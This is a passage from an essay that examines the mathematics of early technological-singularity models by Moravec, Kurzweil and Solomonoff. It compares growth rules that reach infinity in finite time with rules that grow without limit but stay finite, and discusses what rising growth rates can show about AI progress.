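The rate of change of ln x is (dx/dt)/x, and u changes at the same rate. So if dx/dt is x multiplied by some function g of 1 + ln x, then

du/dt = g(u).

This removes the factor x and leaves an equation of the same type, one level lower, with u also starting at 1. Solving it for u gives the solution to the original equation, x = exp(u − 1).

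In the squared case, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)^2, substituting u = 1 + ln x gives du/dt = u^2, whose solution is u = 1/(1 − t). Therefore x = exp(1/(1 − t) − 1) = exp(t/(1 − t)), which matches the Maple result. The table lists several cases in terms of u.

| dx/dt | Equation for u | Solution for x | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x u | du/dt = u | exp(e^t − 1) | Never |
| x u^2 | du/dt = u^2 | exp(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |
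| x u^((n + 1)/n) | du/dt = u^((n + 1)/n) | exp((n/(n − t))^n − 1) | t = n |
| x u (1 + ln u) | du/dt = u (1 + ln u) | exp(exp(e^t − 1) − 1) | Never |
| x u (1 + ln u)^2 | du/dt = u (1 + ln u)^2 | exp(exp(t/(1 − t)) − 1) | t = 1 |

In each of the last two rows, the equation for u already appears higher in the table as an equation for x. Because x is infinite exactly when u is, they either become infinite at the same time or both stay finite. Raising the last factor to the power (n + 1)/n therefore puts the singularity at t = n, however many logarithms come before it.

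One of Moravec's examples squares only the logarithm and leaves the 1 outside:

dx/dt = x (1 + (ln x)^2), which gives x = exp(tan(t)).

It is simpler here to follow ln x, which satisfies the same equation as W in the 1999 model with V = W^2. The solution is therefore again a tangent, which becomes infinite at π/2.

Ord organises his analysis around the same boundary and credits Moravec with finding it. Growth rules on opposite sides of it can differ very little. Under a rule with the factor 1 + ln x, growth never reaches infinity, but it does if that factor is raised to the power 1.01. Yet at x = 1,000,000, where the factor is about 15, the two speeds differ by less than 3 per cent.

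### Moravec's infinite product

Moravec ended the 2003 note with a question. Write lp(x) for 1 + ln x, lp(lp(x)) for the same operation done twice, and so on. What happens if one goes on multiplying for ever,

x × lp(x) × lp(lp(x)) × lp(lp(lp(x))) × ... ?

He imagined a function "still barely faster than linear" and yet only infinitesimally away from a singularity.

His own solutions suggest a problem, because each extra factor makes x larger at a fixed date, and the values show no sign of converging. At t = 1, x is 2.7 with one factor, 5.6 with two, 97 with three and about 5 × 10^41 with four.

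In fact the product is infinite for every x above 1. The following calculation does not come from a published source, but it is short enough to check by hand. If one factor is 1 + d, where d is positive, the next is 1 + ln(1 + d), and when d is small ln(1 + d) is about d − d^2/2. The factors therefore approach 1 more and more slowly, and after k steps the excess over 1 is about 2/k. An infinite product of factors above 1 is finite only if their excesses have a finite sum. Here that sum behaves like 2/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + ..., which is infinite.

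The approximation can be replaced by an exact bound. For every positive d, ln(1 + d) is at least d/(1 + d/2), so 1/d rises by at most 1/2 at each step. The excess therefore never shrinks faster than estimated, whatever value above 1 the product starts from.

With x = 2, the first ten factors multiply to about 29, the first hundred to about 2,200 and the first thousand to over 200,000. Multiplying the number of factors by ten eventually multiplies the result by a hundred. At x = 1 every factor is exactly 1, so the product is 1. For any x above 1 the product is infinite, because the 1 that Moravec added to each logarithm keeps every factor above 1. The product therefore cannot serve as the speed in a growth equation.

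A repaired version uses plain logarithms and stops multiplying when they become small. It turned up five years later as problem A4 of the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition (2008), a contest for university students in North America. The problem defines

f(x) = x when x is at most e, and f(x) = x f(ln x) when x is larger.

The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is 13.8, which is above e, so f(1,000,000) also includes the logarithm of 13.8. That is 2.63, which is below e, so there are no further factors, and f(1,000,000) is 1,000,000 × 13.8 × 2.63, or about 36 million. The product has finitely many factors for every x, so f(x) is always finite. As x grows, f(x) eventually exceeds x ln x, x ln x ln(ln x) and every other product of this form with a fixed number of logarithms.

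The contest problem was to determine whether the sum of 1/f(n) over all whole numbers n converges. It diverges, and the proof by Kedlaya and Ng (2008), in *Solutions to the 69th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, also answers the question about singularities. They divide the range of x into blocks at 1, e, e^e, e^(e^e) and so on. Within the kth block, f is the product x × ln x × ln(ln x) × … with exactly k factors. If y is the result of taking the logarithm of x k times, then by the chain rule dx equals this product times dy. So dx/f(x) equals dy, and y runs from 0 to 1 across the block. Each block therefore adds exactly 1 to the integral of 1/f. Because there are infinitely many blocks, the integral diverges and the blow-up condition fails.

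This means that a quantity obeying dx/dt = f(x) and starting at x = 1 crosses each block in one unit of time. It reaches 2.7 at t = 1, 15 at t = 2 and 3.8 million at t = 3. At t = 4 it has about 1.7 million digits. It outgrows the double exponential and every higher rung of Moravec's ladder, but it is finite at all times.

This function isn't the last one before a singularity, though. If the rule f takes time τ(x) to reach x, then multiplying f by 1 + τ(x) gives a rule that takes only ln(1 + τ(x)). That time still grows without limit, so x still doesn't become infinite in finite time. Multiplying f by (1 + τ(x))^2 instead makes x infinite at t = 1. Since any positive rule without a singularity can be multiplied by its own 1 + τ(x), there is always a faster rule that also lacks one. Moravec's function an infinitesimal distance from the edge therefore does not exist.

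In 1999 Moravec had guessed that growth just before the edge would be "non-computably rapid", meaning faster than anything a computer program could calculate. He was wrong about the towers of exponentials above, which are computable, but growth without a singularity can be that fast. Any smooth curve that keeps rising and passes every level without becoming infinite at any date defines a rule of the form dx/dt = f(x) with no singularity, where f(x) is the curve's slope at height x. Such a curve can grow faster than any program can calculate, but then no program can calculate f either, so nobody could run the model.

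## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his exchange with Moravec

Kurzweil used the same two quantities as Moravec, world knowledge W and computing power V, but arrived at growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applied his law to every "evolutionary process", in which he included both biological evolution and technology.

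### The law in words

According to the law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. For example, engineers who design with computers can produce the next generation of computers sooner. The law also includes a second feedback, in which more cost-effective technology attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

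Kurzweil accepted the objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat, but only for individual methods. He thought that shrinking the transistors on a chip would follow an S-shaped curve and level off by 2019. He expected a new method to then take over, as had already happened four times in computing, which had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He did not expect matter and energy to limit growth during this century. His equations include only the smooth overall trend, without the S-curves or the changes of method, so they cannot represent a delay in replacing one method with another.

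Kurzweil predicts that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The figure matches a sum that applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil obtained the doubling by replotting a list of evolutionary turning points that Theodore Modis had collected, and that Modis then disputed both the method and the independence of the data.

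### From knowledge to spending

The mathematical model, which Kurzweil put in a sidebar to the essay, begins with two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c1 W and dW/dt = c2 V.

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c1 c2 W, so both quantities grow exponentially, at the rate c1 c2. Kurzweil called this "a regular Moore's Law". (He wrote knowledge as c2 times the computing power added up since time zero. Taken literally, that means no knowledge at the start, hence no computing power and no new knowledge, for ever. The model needs a starting stock, W0.)

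Kurzweil's data showed something faster. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. To account for this he brought in N, the spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself. V is computing power per unit of cost, so N times V is all the computing that the money buys. If each device costs a fixed amount, N also tracks the number of devices. Now

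dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 N W.

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c1 c2 N. It is proportional to spending at every moment. Suppose N starts at 1 and grows as e^(gt), and write a for c1 c2. Adding up the growth over time gives

W = W0 exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

which is a double exponential.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil printed a different solution, of the form (C^t)^t. This equals C^(t^2), which is not a double exponential because its growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. Sandberg gives the same t^2 form in his review and also calls it a "double exponential". The t^2 form would be correct if spending grew linearly.

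### Where the acceleration comes from

Because the growth rate simply follows N, the modeller can produce almost any kind of growth by choosing how spending behaves.

| Spending on computation (N) | Growth of knowledge (W) |
|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential |
| Rising in a straight line | Exponential of t^2 |
| Rising exponentially | Double exponential |
| Rising exponentially until some date, then constant | Double exponential until that date, then exponential |
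| Proportional to W | Hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity |

The feedback between knowledge and computing produces only ordinary exponential growth. The extra acceleration comes from the assumption about N, which Moravec called arbitrary in his correspondence with Kurzweil.

His complaint seems right to me only in part if one reads the law in words, where better computing attracts more money.

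In the equations, though, N depends only on time and would keep growing even if computers stopped improving, so the complaint fully applies to them. Sandberg asks why spending should not depend on knowledge, since knowledge presumably enriches the economy that funds it. Kurzweil held that better technology makes the economy grow.

Sandberg adds that any positive feedback from W to N would produce a finite-time singularity, but this is too broad. It holds if N rises as any positive power of W, however small, because the growth exponent is then above 1. But if N rises only logarithmically, as in N = 1 + ln W with the constants set to 1, W follows Moravec's double exponential, which stays finite.

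The constants that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines raise a different problem. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his curve is

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 (about one every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |

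This curve is a true double exponential, unlike the printed solution. Its growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, in a century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending on computation, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in the early 2000s, which implies nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the machines on his chart were the calculators of the US census. Actual spending must have grown much faster than 1.2 per cent a year, and under his equations computing would then have accelerated far more than it did. A double exponential may describe his data, but growing spending, as he modelled it, cannot be the explanation.

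### Do innovations multiply?

Moravec's other objection was that the model is too cautious. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) reproduces part of an email of 15 February 1999 in which Moravec argued that independent innovations multiply, so V = exp(W) should replace V = c1 W. That change turns Kurzweil's steady exponential into a singularity, even with constant spending.

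In the correspondence, Kurzweil disputed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, but he did not hold to that position in print. In the 2001 essay, he granted that innovations generally improve computing by a multiple and called V = c1 W "a conservative assumption". In his answer to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive", but he kept the proportional equation.

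By Kurzweil's account, he and Moravec ended up agreeing that V = exp(W) was too optimistic and V = c1 W too pessimistic. The range between them includes both exponential growth and infinities, so this agreement settled little. Kurzweil also reported the case V = W^2, in which computing resources grow in proportion to knowledge and the result is the tangent curve. This case is close to his verbal statement of the law, in which spending responds to progress. He remarked on "how easily the formulas can produce a mathematical singularity".

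Kurzweil had a better argument, which was that exponential gains in computing often produce only linear gains in knowledge, as in chess. A chess program has to examine many times as many positions to look one move further ahead, so each extra move multiplies the computing power it needs.

The model can include this by letting knowledge grow in proportion to the logarithm of V instead of V. The result then depends on whether innovations multiply. The table leaves out constants and assumes spending does not grow.

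| | dW/dt = V | dW/dt = ln V |
|---|---|---|
| V = W | Exponential | Slower than exponential |
| V = exp(W) | Infinite at a finite date | V grows as a double exponential |

The chess argument removes Moravec's infinity, but combined with Kurzweil's own proportional equation it also removes exponential growth, because each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last. Kurzweil gets the double exponential he wanted only if he also accepts Moravec's point that V = exp(W). The logarithm of V is then W, so dW/dt = W. Knowledge grows exponentially and computing power grows as the exponential of knowledge, with no assumption about spending.

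The rules of chess make the number of positions multiply with every move, and research, such as designing a better chip, may not involve that kind of search. But the example shows that the step from computing to knowledge needs as much defence as the step from knowledge to computing, which had taken up most of the argument.

### A logarithm instead of a power

In his correspondence with Moravec and Vinge, published in 2003, Kurzweil moved to a single equation for the growth of knowledge, k:

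dk/dt = k(1 + log k),

where log is the natural logarithm. As Sandberg quotes him, he found it "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow as a power of itself greater than 1. He thought he could justify two separate factors, one proportional to k and one to its logarithm.

Starting from k = 1, the solution is k = exp(e^t − 1), the double exponential that also appears in Moravec's note of October 2003. The 2001 model gives the same curve when a, g and W0 are all 1. Along that curve, spending N equals e^t, or 1 + ln W, so one could not distinguish the two models using a record of W alone.

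The 2001 and 2003 models differ in what causes the acceleration. If researchers suddenly acquired ten times as much knowledge, the percentage growth rate in the 2001 model would not change, because it depends only on spending, which depends only on the date. Under the 2003 equation, the growth rate would jump. Kurzweil had therefore answered the charge of arbitrariness by making the acceleration a result of the feedback, but he now had to explain why the equation contained a logarithm.

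At one point he wrote the equation wrongly, as

dk/dt = k^(1 + log k),

which turns the bracket from a factor into an exponent. Moravec showed that this version becomes infinite at t = √π/2, or about 0.89. To see why, let u be the logarithm of k. The right-hand side is k times e^(u^2), and du/dt is (dk/dt)/k, so du/dt = e^(u^2). The time to infinity is therefore the integral of e^(−u^2) from zero upwards, half the area under the bell curve, which is √π/2. At k = 1,000 the intended equation gives a speed of about 7,900 and the miswritten one about 5 × 10^23. The exponent in the slip keeps rising with k, so growth eventually outpaces every fixed power of k, including those that Kurzweil had just ruled out as too strong.

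### The value of a network

Kurzweil based his logarithm on the value of networks. He argued that if the number of people on the Internet doubles, the network's value to each user rises but does not double. He assumed that the value to each user is proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, so the total value to all n users is proportional to n log n.

He was disagreeing with Metcalfe's law, which puts the value of a network of n users at n^2 because each user can connect to all the others. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) also argued that n^2 is a significant overestimate and that n log n is closer. The logarithm follows if a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the best one, the third a third as much, and so on, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n grows like ln n. For a user with a million possible contacts, the sum is about 14.4, and a second million adds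 only 0.7.

Metcalfe, who had by then advocated the square law for 26 years, defended it in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*. Zhang and colleagues (2015) agreed with him in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*. If the same reasoning carries over to knowledge, it matters a great deal who is right, because the solution to dk/dt = k^2 becomes infinite in finite time and the solution to dk/dt = k log k does not.

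But this reasoning probably doesn't carry over to the growth of knowledge. A network's value is a benefit to its users, while the growth equation requires the rate at which knowledge produces more knowledge. A telephone network, for example, can be very valuable without helping to produce more telephones. Kurzweil would have to show that each piece of knowledge contributes to new discoveries in proportion to the logarithm of the number of other pieces, and the Internet's value to its users is at best an analogy for that.

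Ord offers a version that avoids this gap. The growing quantity is the number of AI researchers, n, and he supposes that each one contributes to further growth in proportion to the logarithm of n, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Their combined output is then proportional to n log n, and it is a rate of production, as the equation requires. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same split into two factors. Ord considers the form plausible but fragile, since duplicated work or ideas that become harder to find could remove the acceleration.

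The network argument also gives a reason to expect growth slightly stronger than proportional, but it does not establish that the extra factor is exactly logarithmic, as Kurzweil needs to rule out a singularity. As a network grows from a million users to a billion, the logarithm of its size rises by half, and its size raised to the power 0.06 rises by very nearly the same proportion. Over that range, n log n would therefore be hard to distinguish from n^1.06 by measurement, yet a growth rule with an exponent of 1.06 reaches infinity in a finite time.

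### What changed in the 2005 book

Kurzweil revised the mathematics in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept V = c1 W and the exponentially growing resources, and his fitted curve has the same constants as in 2001. He improved the algebra by writing the growth of knowledge as a differential equation with a starting stock. The solution is a genuine double exponential, which replaces the t^2 formula.

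The appendix also covers the cases that had come up in the exchange with Moravec, including power laws with an exponent above 1. If dW/dt = C^W, with C above 1 and knowledge starting from zero, W becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Kurzweil rejected both kinds of equation and, again citing the network argument, proposed dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is the 2003 equation multiplied out. The solution he printed, exp(e^t), omits the −1 in the exponent and so solves dW/dt = W ln W instead, but the growth is double exponential either way.

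The 2005 book derives the double exponential in two ways, from spending that grows by itself and from a network effect. Kurzweil presented these as two routes to the same result, but if both operated at once, growth would be faster than either predicts. With spending N = e^(gt) multiplying the network equation, the logarithm of W would itself grow as a double exponential, making W a triple exponential. W would still be finite at every date, but it would no longer follow the curve he fitted to the data.

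Kurzweil preferred a double exponential to an infinity because it matched the trends and because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But a double exponential also eventually passes any finite limit, so finite resources rule out both equations as permanent descriptions. They don't show which equation is the better guide before the limits begin to matter.

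### A surge without an infinity

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described the Singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He never meant a point at which an equation becomes infinite. Growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and progress would only look infinite to people who could not keep up. *Reinventing humanity*, published in The Futurist in 2006, again defined the Singularity as a period of very fast change, not an instant.

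In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, the transhumanist Max More distinguished a Singularity that is a "wall", beyond which nobody can predict anything, from one that is a "surge" of rapid but continuous change. Kurzweil associated the wall with a mathematical infinity and the surge with exponential growth, and held the surge view himself. He thought people would become better at understanding change by merging with their technology, so at every stage somebody could follow what was happening.

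This definition needs a threshold, the human ability to keep up, and growth can cross it without becoming infinite. Kurzweil located the change at the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns explosive. An exponential has no such point, because the apparent knee moves to another date when the vertical scale changes. A double exponential does have a rising growth rate, but on Kurzweil's fitted curve it rises slowly. In 2045, about when he expected the Singularity, computing per dollar would double every eight months, compared with every fourteen or so in 2000. That change alone is hardly a rupture. His case depends much more on the level computing would have reached by then, and on the claim that machines with that much computing power could think.

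More doubted that everything else would keep pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before there was a visible effect on productivity, because firms had to reorganise to make use of them. Programming tools also seemed to improve slowly. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones, perhaps delaying the transition by a couple of years or by twenty. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that programmers' productivity was also growing exponentially, though at a lower rate. Kurzweil's equations leave out such a lag, because they assume that each gain in knowledge immediately increases computing power.

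## How the choice of function decides the outcome

The three modellers followed different quantities, but nearly all their models fit the common form dy/dt = f(y).

### The early models in one form

In the table, s is again the square root of 2R/A − 1, and the 1985 solution applies when R is greater than A/2. In the first two 1999 rows, t is negative and increases toward zero.

| Model | Assumption | f | Solution | Infinity? |
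|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A fixed budget buys researchers, and their number sets the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper | A(c^2 − 1)/2 + R | s tan(Ast/2 + arctan(1/s)) | Yes |
| Moravec, 1999 | Computers do all the research, and their speed sets its own percentage growth rate | V^2 | −1/t | Yes |
| Moravec, 1999 | The same, with people also contributing | V + V^2 | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) | Yes |
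| Moravec, 1999 | Computing power is proportional to knowledge | 1 + W | e^t − 1 | No |
| Moravec, 1999 | Computing power is proportional to knowledge squared | 1 + W^2 | tan(t) | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Knowledge and computing power feed each other, with constant spending | aW | W0 e^(at) | No |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same, with spending that grows exponentially by itself | None (speed is a e^(gt) W) | W0 exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)] | No |
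| Moravec, 2003 | Speed is a power of size slightly above 1 | x^((n + 1)/n) | (n/(n − t))^n | Yes |
| Moravec, 2003, and *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Speed is size times a logarithmic factor | x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | No |
| Moravec, 2003 | The same, with the factor squared | x(1 + ln x)^2 | exp(t/(1 − t)) | Yes |

The main cases of Solomonoff and Moravec both contain a square, and for the same reason. Both assume that research effort sets the percentage rate at which computing improves. If E is the effort and V is computing power, then

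dV/dt = k E V.

Once computers do the research, effort rises with computing power, so the right-hand side of the equation is the product of two growing quantities. In Moravec's model the effort is V, or 1 + V when people help, which gives V^2 or V + V^2. In Solomonoff's model the effort is the community c, which has to be bought machine by machine on a fixed budget, so the square appears in the equation for c.

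If effort set the amount of improvement instead of the percentage, so that dV/dt = k E, Moravec's case in which computers do all the research would become dV/dt = V, an ordinary exponential. Solomonoff's pair of equations would become dc/dt = R x and dx/dt = A c, which also settle into an exponential, with a growth rate of √(AR). For R = 0.1, the community would end up doubling every 5.3 years, with no infinity point. Kurzweil made this weaker assumption in 2001, which is why his model gives an exponential when spending is constant. Much of the disagreement between the early models therefore results from whether they assume that a researcher adds a fixed percentage or a fixed amount.

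The 2001 model with rising spending does not fit the form at all, because time enters it from outside. If spending grows by 10 per cent a year, a world that reaches a given level of knowledge seven years later than another will progress from there almost twice as fast. For any single history one can eliminate the date, which gives

dW/dt = W [a + g ln(W/W0)].

But the starting stock W0 is now part of the rule, so every history has its own f.

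Ord says the early literature was more flexible in its choice of functions than recent economics-inspired models are. The table supports this mainly for Moravec, who tried several functions to see which would remove the infinity. Solomonoff used a single pair of equations and varied only the budget.

### Growth that a power law leaves out

Ord objects that the power-law family leaves out growth such as dy/dt = y ln y, which is faster than any exponential but does not become infinite in finite time.

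Someone who is unsure about the form of f, and gives y ln y some chance of being right, will not consider the middle case vanishingly unlikely. The argument that such a rule is too special to matter starts from the power law, where economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because p has to be exactly 1. The rule y ln y looks like an even finer edge, but Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the choice of family.

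His reply becomes stronger if one looks at a different family:

dy/dt = y (ln y)^m.

When m is 0, growth is exponential. When m is above 0 and at most 1, growth is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. When m is above 1, it does. The middle case therefore covers a whole interval of m, although it does not exist in the power-law family. With m = 1/2, the solution is an exponential of t^2, the form Kurzweil printed in 2001. Neither family can be considered the natural one without an explanation of where the function comes from.

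Ord derives the logarithm from a community of n researchers who each learn a little from the others. He concedes that the zone in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time is still narrow, and a small change can push growth out of it. If duplication turns n ln n into n^0.95 ln n, the percentage growth rate rises until there are about 485 million researchers and then falls permanently. If some extra benefit of scale turns it into n^1.05 ln n, n reaches infinity in finite time. A community growing from a thousand to a million would show a rising percentage growth rate under all three rules.

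On this evidence alone, Ord would regard the zone as "just something of an interesting footnote". He takes it more seriously because of a separate argument about generation time, the time each round of improvement takes.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* rules out upward curvature of f as a test for whether y becomes infinite in finite time, because curving upward everywhere is neither necessary nor sufficient. The function y ln y curves upward everywhere, but y stays finite at all finite times. To see that the condition is unnecessary, suppose dy/dt = y^2, except that the speed is held at 100 while y goes from 10 to 20. The function no longer curves upward everywhere, and crossing that range takes 0.1 units of time instead of 0.05, but y still becomes infinite, 0.05 units later than before. Slow growth in one range adds to the total time, but the total can still be finite, provided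 that f never falls to zero.

### The same process on different scales

All of this assumes that we know what y measures. In Moravec's case where computers do all the research, y could be either computing power V or knowledge W, which is the logarithm of V. A third scale, e^V, has no particular meaning but is useful for comparison. The table shows all three as they approach infinity.

| Time left | W, where f is e^W | V, where f is V^2 | y = e^V, where f is y (ln y)^2 |
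|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | Over 400,000 digits |

With a time unit of 2.9 years, the last row falls about a minute and a half before computing power and knowledge become infinite. Computing power is then a million times its level at W = 0, while knowledge has reached only 13.8. Both still become infinite on the same date, because when a number grows without bound, so does its logarithm.

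*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats these three rules as different kinds of singular growth, its term for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth under y (ln y)^2 outruns every hyperbola but is less "explosive", since less of it happens in the final moment. Growth under e^y lags behind every hyperbola and catches up at the very end. These differences are real for a given scale, but the table shows that a single process can produce all three curves when measured on different scales.

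*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes the rule for a quantity's logarithm as a slower-growing function than the rule for the quantity itself. This is true of exponential growth, where taking logarithms turns the rule k y into the constant k, but not of Moravec's pair. Although W grows more slowly than V over time, its rule, e^W, rises more steeply than V's rule, V^2.

The same chess results can be described as linear or exponential progress, depending on the scale. Elo, a common rating system, measures playing strength on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

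The same ambiguity affects the distinction between exponential and faster growth. If dy/dt = y ln y, then y grows double exponentially, ln y grows exponentially and ln(ln y) grows linearly. Whether progress is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. The choice of scale has much less effect on whether progress reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, so does the other.

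Measures that are not similar can disagree. Suppose a system attempts tasks one at a time and fails some of them. Its reliability is the percentage it gets right. The reciprocal of its failure rate is the average number of tasks per failure, which is closely related to the "mean time between failures" that engineers use. Let reliability start at 90 per cent and rise by one percentage point a month.

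| Month | Reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with a finite-time singularity at month ten, but reliability has only risen in a straight line to 100 per cent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which uses this pair of measures, borrows a distinction from physics and calls the infinity in tasks per failure a "coordinate singularity". The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

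A widely used measure of AI progress is similar in some ways. The research organisation METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in the test at any length with perfect reliability. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the test does not cover.

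This matters for the early models because they all measure hardware or the knowledge behind it. The two measures would be similar under Kurzweil's chess argument, in which knowledge grows with the logarithm of computing power. But if some abilities stop improving however much computing power is available, we can infer little about them from an infinity in V. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a current reason to take this possibility seriously, namely that much recent progress has relied on training with tasks whose answers a program can check. Unlimited computing power might not be enough for tasks without such a check.

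### Rising growth rates as evidence

Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Growth is faster than exponential, and someone who assumed a power law would conclude that an infinity was on the way. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t^2), as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calculates, and this is finite at every date. The corresponding rule is

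dy/dt = y √(0.2 ln y),

which is the family y (ln y)^m again, with m = 1/2.

Three months of data cannot confirm this rule either. They determine f only at the levels the measure has already passed through, but whether the measure reaches infinity depends on f at all higher levels. The next table extends the same record in four ways from the third month, when size is set to 1 and growth is at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a month.

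| What happens next | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth rate stays at 30 per cent | 1.35 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| The growth rate keeps rising by 10 points a month | 1.42 | 3.9 | 37 |
| The growth rate rises in proportion to size | 1.43 | 10 | Infinite since month 3.3 |
| Growth levels off at ten times the present size | 1.34 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

After another month, the values in the second and third rows differ by less than 1 per cent, even though one reaches infinity less than two and a half months later and the other always stays finite.

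The usual measure of the feedback's strength is its elasticity, the percentage by which speed rises when size rises by 1 per cent. For a power law the elasticity equals p at every size, so one good measurement would be enough to determine the outcome. For other rules it changes as growth proceeds, so a single measurement can mislead in either direction. In the monthly example the elasticity is 2.1 at month three, slightly above the value for a square law, but it falls to 1.1 by month ten, and growth never reaches infinity. In Moravec's case the elasticity of knowledge equals W, so when W is 0.5 the elasticity is also 0.5. That suggests diminishing returns, although an infinity is only 0.6 time units away. At that same moment the elasticity of computing power is 2.

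Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more hopeful about this kind of test. They propose estimating the elasticity from records that operators already keep, such as power use and benchmark scores, to certify safety or flag a risk of runaway growth. They prove that if speed is at least a y^p, with p above 1, at every level of y beyond some threshold, then y becomes infinite by a date they can calculate. The theorem is correct, but operators can't fully check its condition from their records, because it also covers levels that no system has reached.

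Jafari and colleagues' capability scale creates further problems. It measures how far a system's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum, and is set to zero at a reference date. If the minimum really is irreducible, the score can't become infinite, whatever happens to the underlying technology. The elasticity will also be close to zero just after the reference date, however strong the feedback is, because even a modest gain is an enormous percentage of a score near zero.

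*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends watching how the elasticity changes. That would be hard to do if y grows at the rate y (ln y)^m, because the elasticity is then 1 + m/ln y, which falls towards 1 whether or not y reaches infinity in finite time. When y is a million, the elasticity is 1.04 for m = 0.5, where y does not reach infinity in finite time, and 1.11 for m = 1.5, where it does. Few measurements of research productivity are likely to be precise enough to distinguish the two, and the choice of scale is a separate problem.

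Evidence about causes could help more in choosing f than a better fit to the curve. Studies of chip design, for example, might show whether extra effort improves chips by a percentage or by a fixed amount, or whether some step still has to wait for a factory. Such findings would give a reason to expect a particular f beyond the range of the data. Sandberg puts more weight on how well a model fits past and present growth than on whether it breaks down in the future. That seems right for judging a model within the range where it has been tested, but several models that predict different futures may fit that range equally well.

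Researchers can also use evidence to answer questions about finite amounts of growth, because the time needed to get from one size to another depends only on f between those sizes. For example, n ln n and n^1.06 can both be scaled so that n grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year when it is a million. Growing from a million to a billion then takes 5.6 years under the first rule and 5.7 under the second. Under the second rule, n reaches infinity after 16.7 years, which never happens under the first. But hundred-trillion-fold growth from a million takes 16.6 years under the first rule and 14.3 under the second, so even over that range the choice of rule moves the date by less than two and a half years.

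## What an infinity in the equations means

Solomonoff's and Moravec's main equations imply that a research community will become infinite, or a computer infinitely fast, at a calculable date. Since neither can happen, one response is to reject the equations. Another is to trust them up to some point before the infinity, but then one has to explain what stops the growth, and when.

### Infinite output before Christmas

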